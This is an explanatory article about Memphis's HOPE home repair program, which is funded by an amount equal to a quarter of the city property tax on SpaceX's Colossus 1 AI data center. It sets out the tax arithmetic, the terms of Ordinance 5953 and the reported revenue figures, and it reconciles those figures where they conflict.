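# The Memphis home repair program funded by taxes on SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center

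## The data center, its neighbors and the November 2026 announcement

HOPE, short for Housing, Opportunity, Programs and Empowerment, is a home repair program in Memphis, Tennessee. The city funds it with an amount equal to part of the property tax it collects on Colossus 1, a data center in Southwest Memphis whose computers train and run artificial intelligence models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, owns the site. The neighborhoods around the data center are mostly Black and poor, and many of their houses are old.

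In mid-November 2026 the city announced how it would spend the first year's money, $3,259,282. HOPE gets the largest share, $2 million, or about 61%. According to Tom's Hardware's *$3.26 million in SpaceX AI data center revenue will be pumped back*, low- and moderate-income homeowners, and in some cases renters, can receive up to $25,000 each. The money can pay for structural, roof, plumbing, heating and air conditioning work, for changes that make a home accessible to a disabled resident, and for some exterior work such as painting and fencing. The aid is a forgivable loan, which recipients don't have to repay if they meet set conditions for three years. The other $1.26 million goes to neighborhood cleanup, demolition of vacant buildings, grants to local organizations and some smaller items.

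The program serves what the city calls Investment Zone 1, the part of Memphis within five miles of Colossus 1. Stephen Hackett, a Memphis blogger, noted that some of the projects funded outside HOPE will probably extend beyond that area (Hackett (2026), in *City Uses Data Center Tax Revenue to Assist Memphians with Home Repair*).

### City tax money, not SpaceX's earnings

The $3.26 million is property tax, which SpaceX owes in Memphis as other owners of taxable property do. Once the company has paid, the city can spend the money. Headlines about the announcement tended to call it SpaceX revenue, but it is neither a share of what SpaceX's customers pay the company nor a gift. Tom's Hardware used the word "revenue", as did the local television station FOX13 Memphis in *Memphis directs $3.26 million in SpaceXAI revenue to South Memphis housing*. SpaceXAI is the AI business of SpaceX.

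Under the 2025 Community Benefits Ordinance (*Ordinance No. 5953*), Memphis takes the unusual step of setting aside money for the benefit of the areas around AI sites, equal to 25% of the property tax it has collected on those sites. If $3,259,282 is a quarter of the tax collected on Colossus 1, the total was about $13 million, which leaves nearly $9.8 million for the city's other spending.

The Memphis Flyer reported in July 2026 that $3,259,282 was the total collected. That can't be right if the 25% rule applied, because the city is spending the whole $3.26 million, and a quarter of the reported total would be only about $815,000. The ordinance creates no tax and raises no rate, so SpaceX's bill would be the same without it, although the Tri-State Defender, another Memphis newspaper, described it as a "groundbreaking property tax targeting data centers."

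The ordinance itself therefore costs SpaceX nothing. It leaves the city with $3.26 million less for other purposes. The loose version still has some merit, because without Colossus 1 the city would not have had this particular $13 million to divide. The Czech news site Centrum.cz was more exact than most American sites, reporting in *Muskovo obří AI centrum vydělává miliony. Část peněz teď dostanou lidé* that the money is neither direct compensation for harm from the data center nor a voluntary gift from SpaceX to its neighbors.

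Three terms come up throughout the story, and each has a fairly plain meaning.

Property tax is a yearly charge on the value of what a person or company owns. A business in Memphis pays it on land and buildings (real property) and on movable equipment such as servers (personal property), and owes it even when the business loses money. Memphis and Shelby County, which surrounds it, each levy their own tax, and the 25% applies only to what the city collects.

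The size of the first fund depended on tax receipts from Memphis's 2026 fiscal year, which ran from July 2025 to June 2026. Residents therefore could not apply for repairs until November 2026. Tax money for fiscal year 2027 began to arrive in October 2026, and the city's plans for it include a second SpaceX site.

Planners use "community benefit" to mean money, jobs or services for people living near a large project, usually because they put up with more of its noise, traffic or pollution than anyone else. In many American cities, the developer promises these benefits in a contract with neighborhood groups. Memphis set up its version by city law, so the council decides each year how much to appropriate and for what, and the company has no formal say.

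### Colossus 1

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory at 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road (Brandon LaGrone, Daily Memphian, *Memphis advisory board finalizes 11 community priorities for $3 million AI fund*). On June 5, 2024, the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, announced that xAI, Musk's AI company, planned to turn the plant into a "Gigafactory of Compute." The chamber called the project the largest investment in the city's history by a company new to the area (*Velocity Meets Potency*, 2024). The project still needed approval from several bodies, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that generates most of the region's electricity.

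Elected officials had little warning. Councilwoman Yolanda Cooper-Sutton found out about the project from the evening news on the day it was announced, according to Michigan Public (2024). *Local Reporter Neil Strebig on Covering xAI's Expansion in Memphis and Beyond* (Hendrix, 2026) described a site that came online at record speed and "almost immediately drew questions" about transparency, air quality and water use. Some of the later argument about the fund arose because many residents first heard of the project when it was already settled.

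Tom's Hardware reported that Colossus 1 became fully operational in May 2025, with about 220,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) and 300 megawatts of power. GPUs are chips that do many simple calculations at once, which is what AI models need. Three hundred megawatts is roughly the average demand of 250,000 American homes. Equipment on that scale also brings in a lot of tax revenue. Townhall's *Memphis Mayor Confirms That Data Centers Bring Prosperity* (2026) quoted Mayor Paul Young as saying that the project had been the second-largest taxpaying property in Shelby County the year before.

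In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, including Colossus 1. On May 6 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and competes with xAI, said it would take all of the site's capacity. Anthropic was short of computing power and had been limiting its customers' usage. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) quoted the company as expecting more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs within the month. Musk's own AI business would keep running at Colossus 2, a separate installation, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). So the computers whose taxable value helps set the size of the fund now mostly serve Claude's users. The deal had little effect on the first year's money, because fiscal year 2026 had less than two months left when Anthropic announced it.

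Colossus 2 straddles the Tennessee-Mississippi border, and sources differ on where they place it. The Memphis Flyer puts the second Memphis site on Tulane Road in Whitehaven, a neighborhood in the south of the city, while Hendrix puts Colossus 2 in Southaven, Mississippi. Hackett describes gas turbines on the Mississippi side powering processors on the Tennessee side, in some cases right across the street. A third data center, costing $20 billion, is going up in Southaven, according to a January 2026 Associated Press report (The Independent's *Elon Musk's xAI to build $20 billion data center in Mississippi*). Memphis can tax only what is in Memphis, so the buildings in Mississippi add nothing to the home repair fund.

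### The people within five miles

The City of Memphis defined the area that benefits as land in Memphis within five miles of the AI property. A full circle of that radius would cover about 79 square miles, but the zone is smaller because the site is near the Mississippi River, which forms the border with Arkansas.

Officials and reporters often refer to the zone by the ZIP code 38109, which covers much of Southwest Memphis, including the neighborhoods of Westwood and Boxtown. Freed people founded Boxtown in the 1860s. The ZIP code does not match the zone exactly. When the City of Memphis asked residents how it should spend the AI tax money, it addressed 38109, 38106 and 38116 together.

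The Associated Press described the communities near the Memphis facility as predominantly Black. *In Memphis, Investors Benefit From AI Boom While the Public Bears Its Cost*, a Truthout opinion piece critical of the data centers, similarly called Westwood and Whitehaven historically Black communities.

The Tri-State Defender reported about 11,000 homes within the boundary, many built before 1960, and a median family income of around $37,500, compared with roughly $100,000 nationally. The paper cited no census table for its local figures, so they are best treated as approximate, but they give a fair idea of the problem that HOPE is meant to address. A house built before 1960 is now more than 65 years old, and so are its pipes and wiring if no owner has replaced them. A $25,000 repair would take two thirds of a $37,500 pre-tax income, and many owners in that position patch the roof and put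 off the full repair.

Industry was there long before xAI, and an oil refinery, a steel mill and a gas-fired power plant operate in the same part of the city. Tennessee Tribune's *Memphis Residents worry health concerns will be sidelined for $3 million AI funds* described neighborhoods "harmed by years of legacy pollution from nearby industrial facilities." It quoted Cooper-Sutton, who sits on the council that spends the tax money, as saying that the health problem existed long before xAI came. Amanda Garcia, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, which has been among xAI's main critics, told Michigan Public in 2024 that AI was imposing the same kinds of pollution burdens that industry had imposed for a century. Neither quantified the burden, and how much the data center has added to it, chiefly through the gas turbines that power it, is disputed.

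This history explains some of the wariness about the fund. Residents had lived beside heavy industry for decades when they heard about the data center and, a year later, about the fund that would receive a share of its taxes. Hackett was "no fan" of how Memphis leaders had handled the data centers, but argued that the taxes should pay for programs like HOPE and that the residents most affected should get the most help.

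### Timeline, June 2024 to November 2026

- **June 5, 2024:** The Greater Memphis Chamber announces that xAI will build a supercomputer in the former factory.
- **December 4, 2024:** xAI reveals a plan to expand Colossus to more than a million GPUs, according to Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Memphis Announces Expansion Of Supercomputer with Addition Of Tech Companies* (2024).
- **May 2025:** Colossus 1 becomes fully operational.
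- **August 19, 2025:** The city council votes 11-0 to direct property tax money from xAI's two Memphis data centers to nearby communities (Dries (2025), in *City Council votes on xAI tax revenue, MATA money, Oak Court OK*).
- **February 2026:** SpaceX acquires xAI.
- **May 6, 2026:** Anthropic announces that it will use all of Colossus 1.
- **June 30, 2026:** Fiscal year 2026 ends.
- **July 21, 2026:** Mayor Young's administration shows the council a first spending plan, with $1.4 million for home repair. The figure later rises to $2 million.
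- **October 9, 2026:** Young orders a 90-day working group to draw up guidelines for data centers, as reported in Daily Memphian's *Young orders 90-day data center review*.
- **Autumn 2026:** The council approves a 135-day moratorium, or temporary halt, on data centers, according to Daily Memphian's *Data center discussion returns to Memphis City Council*.
- **Mid-November 2026:** The city announces the $3,259,282 in spending and opens HOPE to applicants for ten days.
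- **November 18, 2026:** Advocates are asking the city to extend the deadline (Johnson (2026), in *Advocates Call for Deadline Extension on City's HOPE Initiative*).

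## How the data center's property tax bill is calculated

Memphis collected about $13 million in property tax on Colossus 1 for 2025. Three numbers determine a bill like that:

**tax = appraised value × assessment ratio × tax rate**

The Shelby County assessor estimates what the property is worth, and both Memphis and the county use this estimate, called the appraised value. Multiplying it by the assessment ratio, the fraction of the value that local governments may tax, gives the assessed value. Memphis and the county each set a rate in dollars per $100 of assessed value, so a rate of $2.69 means a tax of 2.69% of that value.

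### Ratios, dates and rates

Tennessee's constitution fixes the assessment ratios. The Tennessee State Board of Equalization's *2025 Tax Aggregate Report of Tennessee* (2025) lists them as 40% for commercial and industrial real property, 30% for business personal property and 25% for homes. A $1 million factory building adds $400,000 to the tax base, and $1 million of servers adds $300,000. Counsel Stack's *Tennessee Statutes* (2026) shows the 30% ratio still in force. That ratio affects the data center's bill more than the 40% ratio does, because most of the value of an AI data center is in its computers.

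Each year's tax is based on the equipment a business has on January 1, according to Ezel's summary of a state attorney general's opinion. The business has until March 1 to send the assessor a list of that equipment, with what it paid and when. Servers that arrive after January 1 generally go untaxed until the following year. This probably lowered the first bill for Colossus 1, which did not become fully operational until May 2025.

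The county's rate for 2025 was $2.69. According to WKNO's *BTH* (2026), commissioners were choosing in June 2026 between keeping that rate, which would have brought in nearly $9 million more, and adopting a state-certified rate of $2.66. According to Dries (2026), in *County Commission passes budget with new property tax rate*, they set a new rate, with extra decimal places, on June 29. A difference of three cents per $100 changes SpaceX's county bill of almost $28 million by only roughly $300,000.

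Memphis's tax rate seems to have been close to the county's. If both governments taxed Colossus 1 at the same value, their 2025 receipts imply a city rate of about $2.80, though late payments or corrections could distort that figure. Council member Janika White told WKNO in June 2026 that there had been little discussion of changing the city's rate. The worked example below uses a city rate of $2.69, so its results could be off by several percent.

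The taxable value of business equipment can also be reduced between countywide reappraisals. As house prices rise, the values on the assessor's books fall behind the market. The state measures the gap with an appraisal ratio, which is the value on the books divided by the sale price. *Tangible Personal Property/Assessor*, from CTAS, the University of Tennessee's advisory service for counties, explains that the taxable value of business equipment must be multiplied by the same ratio. Otherwise, businesses would pay tax on the full value of their equipment while homeowners paid on outdated values.

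Shelby County's ratio was 1.0000 in 2025, so Colossus 1 got no reduction that year. At a ratio of 0.90, the tax on its servers would fall by 10% even if the equipment stayed the same. Early in 2025, the county's finance office expected to recover $31 million that a lower ratio had cost the county over the previous two fiscal years, The Daily Memphian reported.

### A billion dollars of servers over three years

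Assessors normally value a used server with a depreciation table set by state law, rather than by estimating its resale price. The table gives the percentage of the original cost that still counts each year. Justia's *2020 Tennessee Code* (2020) puts computers in a group with a three-year life, which counts at 67% of cost in the first year, 33% in the second and 20% from then on. Blount County's *Tangible Personal Property Schedule* (2026), the form that businesses in another Tennessee county fill in, lists the same percentages for tax year 2026.

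Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers in 2024 and has them running by January 1, 2025. At a rate of $2.69 and an appraisal ratio of 1, the city's tax works out as follows.

| Tax year | Share of cost that counts | Appraised value | Assessed value (30%) | City tax | A quarter of the city tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 67% | $670 million | $201 million | $5.41 million | $1.35 million |
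| 2026 | 33% | $330 million | $99 million | $2.66 million | $0.67 million |
| 2027 | 20% | $200 million | $60 million | $1.61 million | $0.40 million |

The city collects about $9.7 million over the three years, more than half of it in the first. After the third year, the tax stays at $1.61 million a year for as long as the company keeps the servers in use. The county collects a similar amount at its own rate.

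Computers lose taxable value much faster than most other equipment. Manufacturing machinery is valued for tax at 88%, 75% and 63% of its cost in its first three years, so a billion dollars of factory machines would bring in nearly twice as much tax over that period as the same amount spent on computers. If a city replaces a factory with a data center of equal cost, its tax base will shrink faster unless the computers are regularly replaced.

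New purchases offset the revenue lost as older equipment depreciates. If the company in the example bought another $1 billion of servers every year, the city would collect $5.41 million in 2025, $8.07 million in 2026 and $9.68 million in 2027, because it would tax each new batch as well as the remaining value of the older ones. Truthout mentioned a newly announced $659 million expansion of the Memphis supercomputer. If all of that were spent on computers, it would add about $3.6 million to the city's tax revenue in the first year.

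Tax receipts drop quickly without new purchases. If everything the city taxed at Colossus 1 in 2025 was first-year computer equipment, and SpaceX never bought any more, the city's $13 million would shrink to about $6.4 million for 2026 and $3.9 million for 2027. The Community Benefits Fund would fall from $3.26 million to $1.6 million and then to just under $1 million. These figures are rough because the building doesn't depreciate this way and some of the equipment probably belongs in groups that depreciate more slowly.

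According to CTAS, an owner may report a value other than the standard depreciated cost if it is closer to fair market value, and the assessor may ask for evidence. An owner would have reason to report a lower value if a new generation of chips made the old ones nearly worthless. But if AI chips were scarce, they might be worth more than the standard 33% of their cost in their second year.

County Commissioner Michael Whaley told WKNO that fast-changing technology could affect the data center's future valuations, and he urged a more conservative view of the tax revenue. White gave a similar warning. SpaceX's taxes helped put Memphis $16.6 million ahead of its budget in November 2026, according to The Daily Memphian's *Why is Memphis $16.6 million ahead?*.

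### Reconciling the reported figures

Officials and reporters have given at least seven figures for the tax on Musk's Memphis data centers. Most are compatible because they cover different years, sites and governments.

| Source of the figure | Amount | Tax year | Government | Memphis sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County officials' estimate, January 2025 | At least $13.5 million | 2025 | Reports differ | Colossus 1 |
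| Estimate from tax records, April 2025 | Over $30 million | 2025 | City and county | Colossus 1 |
| Mayor Young's figure | About $25 million | 2025 | City and county | Colossus 1 |
| Payment to the county, February 2026 | $12,512,756 | 2025 | County | Colossus 1 |
| City receipts implied by the fund | $13,037,128 | 2025 | City | Colossus 1 |
| County projection, March 2026 | Almost $28 million | 2026 | County | Both |
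| Mayor Young's figure, November 2026 | $54 million | 2026 | City and county | Both |

The most exact figure for the city's tax is four times the fund, or $13,037,128. In *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double*, Hardiman reports, citing the county trustee's website, that the company paid the county $12,512,756.12 on February 27, 2026, for its 2025 taxes. The two add up to $25.5 million, which matches the mayor's "about $25 million". The total is also close to the forecast Young gave the television station WREG in 2025, when he was promoting the ordinance. He expected $25 million in the first year, with about $12 million of it for the city.

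Reports disagree about what the January 2025 estimate of $13.5 million covered. Hardiman (2025), in *‘Conservative’ estimates show xAI could bring city, county $13.5 million in revenue*, presented it as the total for both governments, while a later budget story in The Daily Memphian gave it as the county's share alone. The estimate was about $1 million too high if it covered only the county, but the actual total was nearly double the estimate if it covered both governments.

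The April 2025 estimate was at least $4.5 million higher than what the two governments appear to have collected. Hardiman's *Here's what xAI will pay in property taxes* calculated "more than $30 million" from public records and projected tax rates, and those rates may explain the gap. The Tri-State Defender explained that when a countywide reappraisal raises property values, counties must lower their rates so that they don't collect more than the year before. Homeowners get the lower rate along with a higher appraisal, but a server's appraisal depends on what it cost, so a data center can get the lower rate without a higher appraisal. If the April estimate used rates from before the 2025 reappraisal, it would have been too high.

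The county expected its receipts to rise 122% in 2026, to almost $28 million, as the company's second Memphis data center joined the tax rolls. In November, Townhall quoted Young as putting the 2026 total at $54 million. Subtracting the county's projection leaves about $26 million for the city, twice what it collected on Colossus 1 for 2025.

The appraisals reported in March 2026 also cover both sites. Hardiman (2026) reported $3.5 billion in *XAI properties appraised at $3.5 billion, documents show*, and Truthout reported roughly $3.4 billion. Both figures are consistent with the projected tax. If nearly all of the property is equipment, $3.5 billion × 30% × 2.69% gives the county $28.2 million, and $3.4 billion gives it $27.4 million. The $3.4 billion appraisal is not comparable to the first year's $25 million in tax, which came from one site a year earlier.

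A county payment of $12.5 million at $2.69 per $100 of assessed value implies that Colossus 1 had an assessed value of about $465 million in 2025, and an appraised value of up to $1.55 billion. The Tennessee State Board of Equalization's tables for that year list a total assessed value of about $2.08 billion for all business equipment in Memphis. Colossus 1, which occupies a former appliance factory, therefore accounted for roughly a fifth of that total, but only about 2% of the city's whole tax base, which also includes houses, offices and utilities.

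### No abatement, and a bill well short of $12 billion

Cities often try to attract large employers with tax abatements, which forgive part of a company's property tax for some years, but xAI had none. Young told WREG that, unlike many developers, the company had not asked for public incentives at the start. He gave this as a reason residents had heard so little about the project before it launched.

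Apart from any local property tax breaks, data centers in Tennessee can qualify for state tax credits and for grants from the state's FastTrack program. A state spokesperson told News From The States in September 2026 that no data center had received FastTrack money. The spokesperson also said that the tax credits were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX has claimed any.

Even without an abatement, the bill was much smaller than the company's reported investment would suggest. xAI and the Greater Memphis Chamber had said the company invested $12 billion in the old factory. If all of that had been computer equipment in its first taxable year, the formula would give $12 billion × 67% × 30% × 2.69%, or about $65 million for the city and a similar amount for the county. The two governments collected about a fifth of those amounts.

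Phillips (2025), in *The Early Word*, a Daily Memphian newsletter, reported that the company would pay tax on only $2.2 billion of investment because local tax officials had helped it with "some workarounds", and that this practice was apparently fairly common. The $2.2 billion looks more likely to be the original cost of the equipment than a depreciated value. The first-year rate of 67% would reduce an original cost of $2.2 billion to about $1.47 billion, which is close to the value implied by the $12.5 million the county received. If the $2.2 billion were already a depreciated value, the county should have received nearly $18 million.

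Neither reading explains the other $9.8 billion. Under state law, an investment total can exceed the taxable total for several ordinary reasons, some or all of which may have applied.

- **Timing.** The assessor counts what is in place on January 1. Equipment that the company had ordered but not yet received would appear in an investment total and not in the 2025 appraisal.
- **Unfinished construction.** A business may report equipment at 15% of its cost if it treats that equipment as construction in process for federal income tax. At that rate, $1 billion of servers brings the city about $1.2 million instead of $5.4 million.
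- **Software.** Only software that a computer cannot run without is taxable. Other software is exempt, however much it cost.

The rule on unfinished construction could matter a good deal at a site that was still growing, and it also postpones some of the tax. Once a company starts using the servers, their taxable value can rise from 15% of cost to 67%. Part of the 2026 increase may have come from equipment that was already in Memphis a year earlier.

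Hardiman wrote that the low bill amounted to a tax break for a company that had not formally received one. That describes the result fairly, but any business in Tennessee can use the depreciation table and the 15% rule. The help from officials is more open to question. The published totals don't show whether officials only showed xAI how to fill in the form correctly, which a smaller company could reasonably expect too, or accepted unusually low values. Accepting low values would have been a favor worth millions of dollars a year to xAI, and a quarter of the city's loss would have come out of the neighborhood fund.

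### The assessor's proposal for a different tax

Javier Bailey, the new Shelby County assessor, wants to change how the state taxes data centers. In October 2026 he said he and other county assessors were working on legislation to assess them differently, according to The Daily Memphian's *Assessor says SpaceXAI, data centers need new tax code*. There is no sign so far of a published bill or a public reply from SpaceX.

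Bailey's earlier comments suggest that he wants more revenue. In September he warned that empty downtown office towers and lost tourism spending were shrinking the county's tax base, and that without new money the cost of government would fall on homeowners (The Daily Memphian's *Shelby County Assessor Bailey warns*). That concern would give him an obvious reason to target equipment that loses 80% of its taxable value by its third year.

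The depreciation table is in state law, so the legislature would have to pass a bill to slow the depreciation of data center computers. Raising the 30% ratio would be much harder, because it is in the state constitution. Even at the current ratio, if computers followed the schedule for manufacturing machinery, the billion dollars of servers in the example would bring Memphis $18.2 million over three years instead of $9.7 million.

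Lawmakers have not taken this up yet. *Summary of Legislation* (Buckley, 2026), a memo from the state comptroller's general counsel to assessors, lists the property assessment laws passed in 2025 and 2026, and none of them changes how assessors value computers or data centers. One adds reporting rules for companies that carry passengers through tunnels, so the legislature is willing to write special provisions for a new kind of business. The earliest it could make a change for data centers is the 2027 session. SpaceX could argue that a longer schedule would tax chips on value they no longer have, and it might avoid part of the increase by using its existing right to claim a lower market value.

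## How the city ordinance sets a quarter of the tax aside

SpaceX's tax payment goes into the city's accounts with everyone else's. Under Ordinance 5953, the city calculates a quarter of the tax on AI property and puts that amount into the Community Benefits Fund, using its general fund or any other money it can legally spend. The ordinance's title, in the City of Memphis's published text, refers to "lawfully available funds of the City, in an amount equal to a portion" of the tax. The money can therefore come from other taxpayers, including homeowners.

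The neighborhoods near Colossus 1 are funded through the council's yearly budget and don't own a share of SpaceX's payment. This puts them in a weaker position than owning a share would, which matters most when money is short.

### From the mayor's proposal to an 11-0 vote

Mayor Young announced the ordinance in June 2025, in a City of Memphis newsletter that mostly defended xAI against its critics. In it, he disputed the claim that the city would get only "pennies" from the project. Home repair was part of the plan from the start, and Young told WREG that month that the money would pay for fixing roofs and heating systems and removing lead from houses.

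Hardiman's *Here’s how Memphis could spend portion of xAI tax money* reports that the city released the draft on a Monday. The council took it up in July. A Memphis ordinance needs three readings, which takes about six weeks. Young told the council that he wanted older residents to be able to stay in their homes, according to The Center Square's *Memphis leaders excited about revenue from xAI but lawsuit looms*. Councilman Edmund Ford Sr. said xAI "may be the best thing that happened to Memphis."

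Some supporters wanted a bigger share. The Rev. Melvin Watkins, senior pastor of Mt. Vernon Baptist Church in Westwood, told the nonprofit newsroom MLK50 that he was thankful for the mayor's approach but that "we would appreciate more than 25%." On the first year's receipts, each extra percentage point would have added about $130,000 to the fund, and a 50% share would have doubled it to $6.5 million. That money would have come out of the rest of the city's budget, which was already tight. Councilwoman White told WKNO in June 2026 that the mayor's latest budget included about $34 million in cuts and another $17 million saved by not filling vacant jobs.

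The share stayed at 25%, and the council passed the ordinance 11-0 on August 19, 2025, Dries reported. Two of the council's 13 members did not vote for or against it. The council was less united in March, when it voted 9-1 with one abstention to sell xAI some city land. Opponents of the data center had little reason to vote against the ordinance, because the tax would be collected either way.

### Which property counts

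The ordinance defines AI infrastructure as the facilities and equipment "needed to power artificial intelligence processes and technologies", including anything required to run a supercomputer. Cooling systems and electrical gear therefore seem to count as well as servers. The definition names no company, so neither SpaceX's purchase of xAI nor Anthropic's use of the computers changes the calculation.

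AI equipment anywhere in Memphis counts toward the set-aside, but land and buildings count only if they appear on a list called Exhibit A, and only while they house AI infrastructure.

Young told MLK50 in July 2025 that the ordinance was meant to apply only to xAI's two sites, and that the council could amend it to add other AI data centers. The literal wording of the rule for equipment, which the city has not followed, would also cover a bank's or a hospital's AI servers. It would draw a five-mile circle around each of them, and the "surrounding" area could soon cover most of Memphis.

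Hoodline's *Memphis Council Debates AI Property Tax Dollars* (2026), an AI-assisted article that cited the Commercial Appeal newspaper, listed three covered properties: Colossus 1, the second data center at 5420 Tulane Road, and 13 acres at 2685 Plant Road. The council sold the Plant Road land to xAI in March 2025 for $820,000. The Tri-State Defender reported that the company planned a wastewater plant there to supply recycled water for cooling Colossus 1. At that price and the $2.69 rate used earlier, the bare land would add only about $2,200 a year to the fund. The Memphis Flyer reported that city officials mentioned only the two data centers when they described the covered properties to an advisory board in spring 2026. The small amount may be why they left out the Plant Road land.

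In August 2026, Councilman JB Smiley Jr. said he had learned from social media that the company was already working on a fourth data center, on land it owned (Wittenberg 2026, *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’*). By October, it had two more data centers under construction in Memphis and the surrounding region, according to CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*.

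If a new site is in Memphis, its servers will count toward the fund as soon as the city collects tax on them, but its land and buildings will count only if the parcel is on Exhibit A. The fund would lose about $269,000 a year for every $100 million of buildings not on the list. The council does not appear to have changed the list since it passed the ordinance. The Tulane Road site enters the calculation for fiscal year 2027 without an amendment because Young had included it from the beginning.

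### Five miles, but only inside Memphis

The ordinance calls the five-mile zone the "Surrounding Area". Its boundary can run through a parcel. The definition does not specify whether to measure from the center of a site or from its edge, and that choice could determine whether a house near the boundary qualifies.

The definition covers only land "in the City", so it excludes everyone across the state line in Mississippi. This matters little at Colossus 1 but a good deal at Tulane Road, which is near the border. When a data center sits on a state line, half of the area within five miles of it, or about 39 square miles, is in the other state. People in Southaven, Mississippi, also live near the company's gas turbines. The NAACP and other groups have sued over alleged pollution from those turbines, according to CBS News.

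Memphis limits the program to its own residents for an ordinary legal reason. The ordinance's preamble relies on the city's power to spend money on programs that benefit them. Southaven or the state of Mississippi would have to set up a similar fund for people across the state line, using tax from the buildings there.

The ordinance treats all the AI property as one group with one surrounding area, so its text would let the council spend the neighborhood share of Colossus 1's taxes near Tulane Road. The Young administration seems to have chosen to keep the first year's money in Investment Zone 1. That was sensible, since the people near Colossus 1 had lived beside an operating data center for longer.

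### What the money can pay for

The council can spend the money on two kinds of "Public Purposes". One is public projects and programs in the Surrounding Area, including constructing, repairing and staffing public buildings, and programs for economic development or the "general welfare" of residents. Home repair does not appear by name, but HOPE fits under general welfare.

The other kind is grants to government bodies and nonprofits. A recipient must serve "the City, including the Surrounding Area", which is a looser test. A charity that works all over Memphis can qualify, and the text does not require it to spend the whole grant within five miles of a data center. This would let some projects outside HOPE extend beyond the zone, as Hackett expected. Affordable housing groups are the only type of recipient the definition singles out.

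Grants to nonprofits must also follow state law and the state comptroller's procedures. The preamble cites a section of the city charter that lets Memphis give general funds to charities caring for "the poor and afflicted". Councilwoman Cooper-Sutton told colleagues in July 2026 that the city was exploring the "legal boundaries" of spending on residents' health, the Memphis Flyer reported. The definition does not exclude health programs, and "general welfare" is broad enough to include many of them.

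The definition has a significant gap because it lets the city use the money for services it would have provided anyway. Suppose Memphis already spends $300,000 a year clearing dumped trash in the zone. It could charge that work to the Community Benefits Fund, spend the savings elsewhere, and still comply with the ordinance, even though the neighborhood would gain nothing. Some laws that set money aside prevent this by requiring a government to keep up its previous spending, but Ordinance 5953 has no such rule. The Tennessee Tribune reported that Councilwoman Pearl Walker told residents it was a misconception that the city would use the money in place of its normal services. Residents would have to compare several years of city budgets to check whether it does.

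### How the city calculates the yearly amount

The ordinance calls the result the "Public Purpose Amount". As a formula, it is:

**yearly amount = 25% × city property tax collected on AI property − money other public bodies allocate to the same area**

The set-aside counts only tax that has been collected, not bills that SpaceX has yet to pay. The city's chief financial officer (CFO) chooses whether "the most recent year" means a tax year, a fiscal year or a calendar year. The CFO used fiscal year 2026 for the first fund. Switching to calendar years could count some payments twice or miss others. For example, a payment made in February 2026 falls in both fiscal year 2026 and calendar year 2026.

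News reports have mostly left out the subtraction, which covers money that "other public entities" allocate during the year "specifically to benefit" the areas around the AI sites. Shelby County is the obvious candidate to provide such money, since it collects about as much tax on Colossus 1 as the city does. The table shows how the first year's fund would have changed if the county had contributed $1 million or, like the city, set aside a quarter of its own $12,512,756.

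| | County gives nothing | County gives $1 million | County gives a quarter of its tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the city's tax | $3,259,282 | $3,259,282 | $3,259,282 |
| County's contribution | $0 | $1,000,000 | $3,128,189 |
| City's amount after subtraction | $3,259,282 | $2,259,282 | $131,093 |
| Total for the area | $3,259,282 | $3,259,282 | $3,259,282 |

The neighborhoods get the same total in every column. The county's $1 million would help the city's general budget, and residents would see no extra money until other public bodies had together given more than $3.26 million. The clause gives the county almost no reason to contribute, though it makes some sense if the city wants the area to receive a certain total, whoever pays. Anyone who lobbies the county commission for a matching fund would do well to ask the city council to repeal the subtraction first. The county could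 also avoid the subtraction by paying for a countywide program that also helps the zone, because that money would not be "specifically" for the area.

The county does not seem to be planning its own fund. Commissioner Whaley told WKNO that in the new fiscal year the data center revenue would mainly make up for a lower county tax rate.

The question could come up even without a county fund. Memphis City Council's *City Council Meeting Agenda* (2025) for September 9 listed a $1,548,900 grant from the county commission for a redevelopment project called Southwest Twin. If that project is inside the zone and the CFO had treated the grant as money specifically for the area, the first fund would have shrunk by almost half. The CFO apparently subtracted nothing, since the fund matches a quarter of the roughly $13 million in city receipts that Young had forecast.

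### The council can appropriate less than 25%

The council decides each year how much of the calculated amount to spend. The allocation is "subject to annual budgeting and appropriation", and the preamble describes the council as appropriating "so much of the Public Purpose Amount as it deems necessary and appropriate". The council could approve half of the amount, or none of it, without breaking or amending the law. The text does not require a later council to make up for a skipped year.

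Public descriptions have been firmer than that. Young's June 2025 newsletter said the ordinance "mandates" reinvesting 25% of the tax, and a 2026 City of Memphis newsletter said the city was "committing" that share. Hoodline wrongly reported that the council is required to appropriate the money every year.

A stricter law would have given residents only limited protection, because any future council could repeal it. But a repeal would take three readings and several weeks of public argument, while a council can underfund the program for a year by putting a smaller number in a budget hundreds of pages long. A council making $34 million in cuts in a single budget could easily be tempted to use a discretionary $3 million elsewhere. The city's spending plan for the first year used the full amount, which is mildly reassuring.

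### When the total reaches $100 million

Young's June 2025 newsletter predicted that the neighborhoods' share could exceed $100 million "over the next decade" as xAI expanded. The ordinance includes the same figure as an "intent", with no deadline, and counts money from other public bodies toward it as well as the city's. Once the CFO finds that the total has reached $100 million, the council must review whether further payments are "necessary or desirable". Nobody has guaranteed that the total will reach that amount, and the payments wouldn't stop automatically if it did.

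Press accounts differ on what was promised. The Tennessee Tribune reported that lawmakers had promised "up to $100 million", which sounds like a cap. The Tri-State Defender reported that the ordinance was expected to raise $100 million for the city, with 25% of it, or $25 million, going to the neighborhoods.

At the first year's rate, the total would take about 31 years to reach $100 million:

$100,000,000 ÷ $3,259,282 = 30.7

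If the first allocation was in 2026, the 31st and last would be in 2056. With inflation at 2.5% a year, it would pay for less than half as much repair work as the first.

The timetable is shorter if based on the 2026 tax bill. Young's figure for that year implies about $26 million for the city, a quarter of which is $6.5 million. If the city allocated $6.5 million every year after the first, the total would pass $100 million with the 16th allocation, in 2041. This assumes that the tax stays at its 2026 level, that the council always appropriates the full 25%, and that other public bodies never contribute more than the city's quarter in any year. Contributions up to that amount would not shorten the timetable, because each outside dollar replaces a city dollar.

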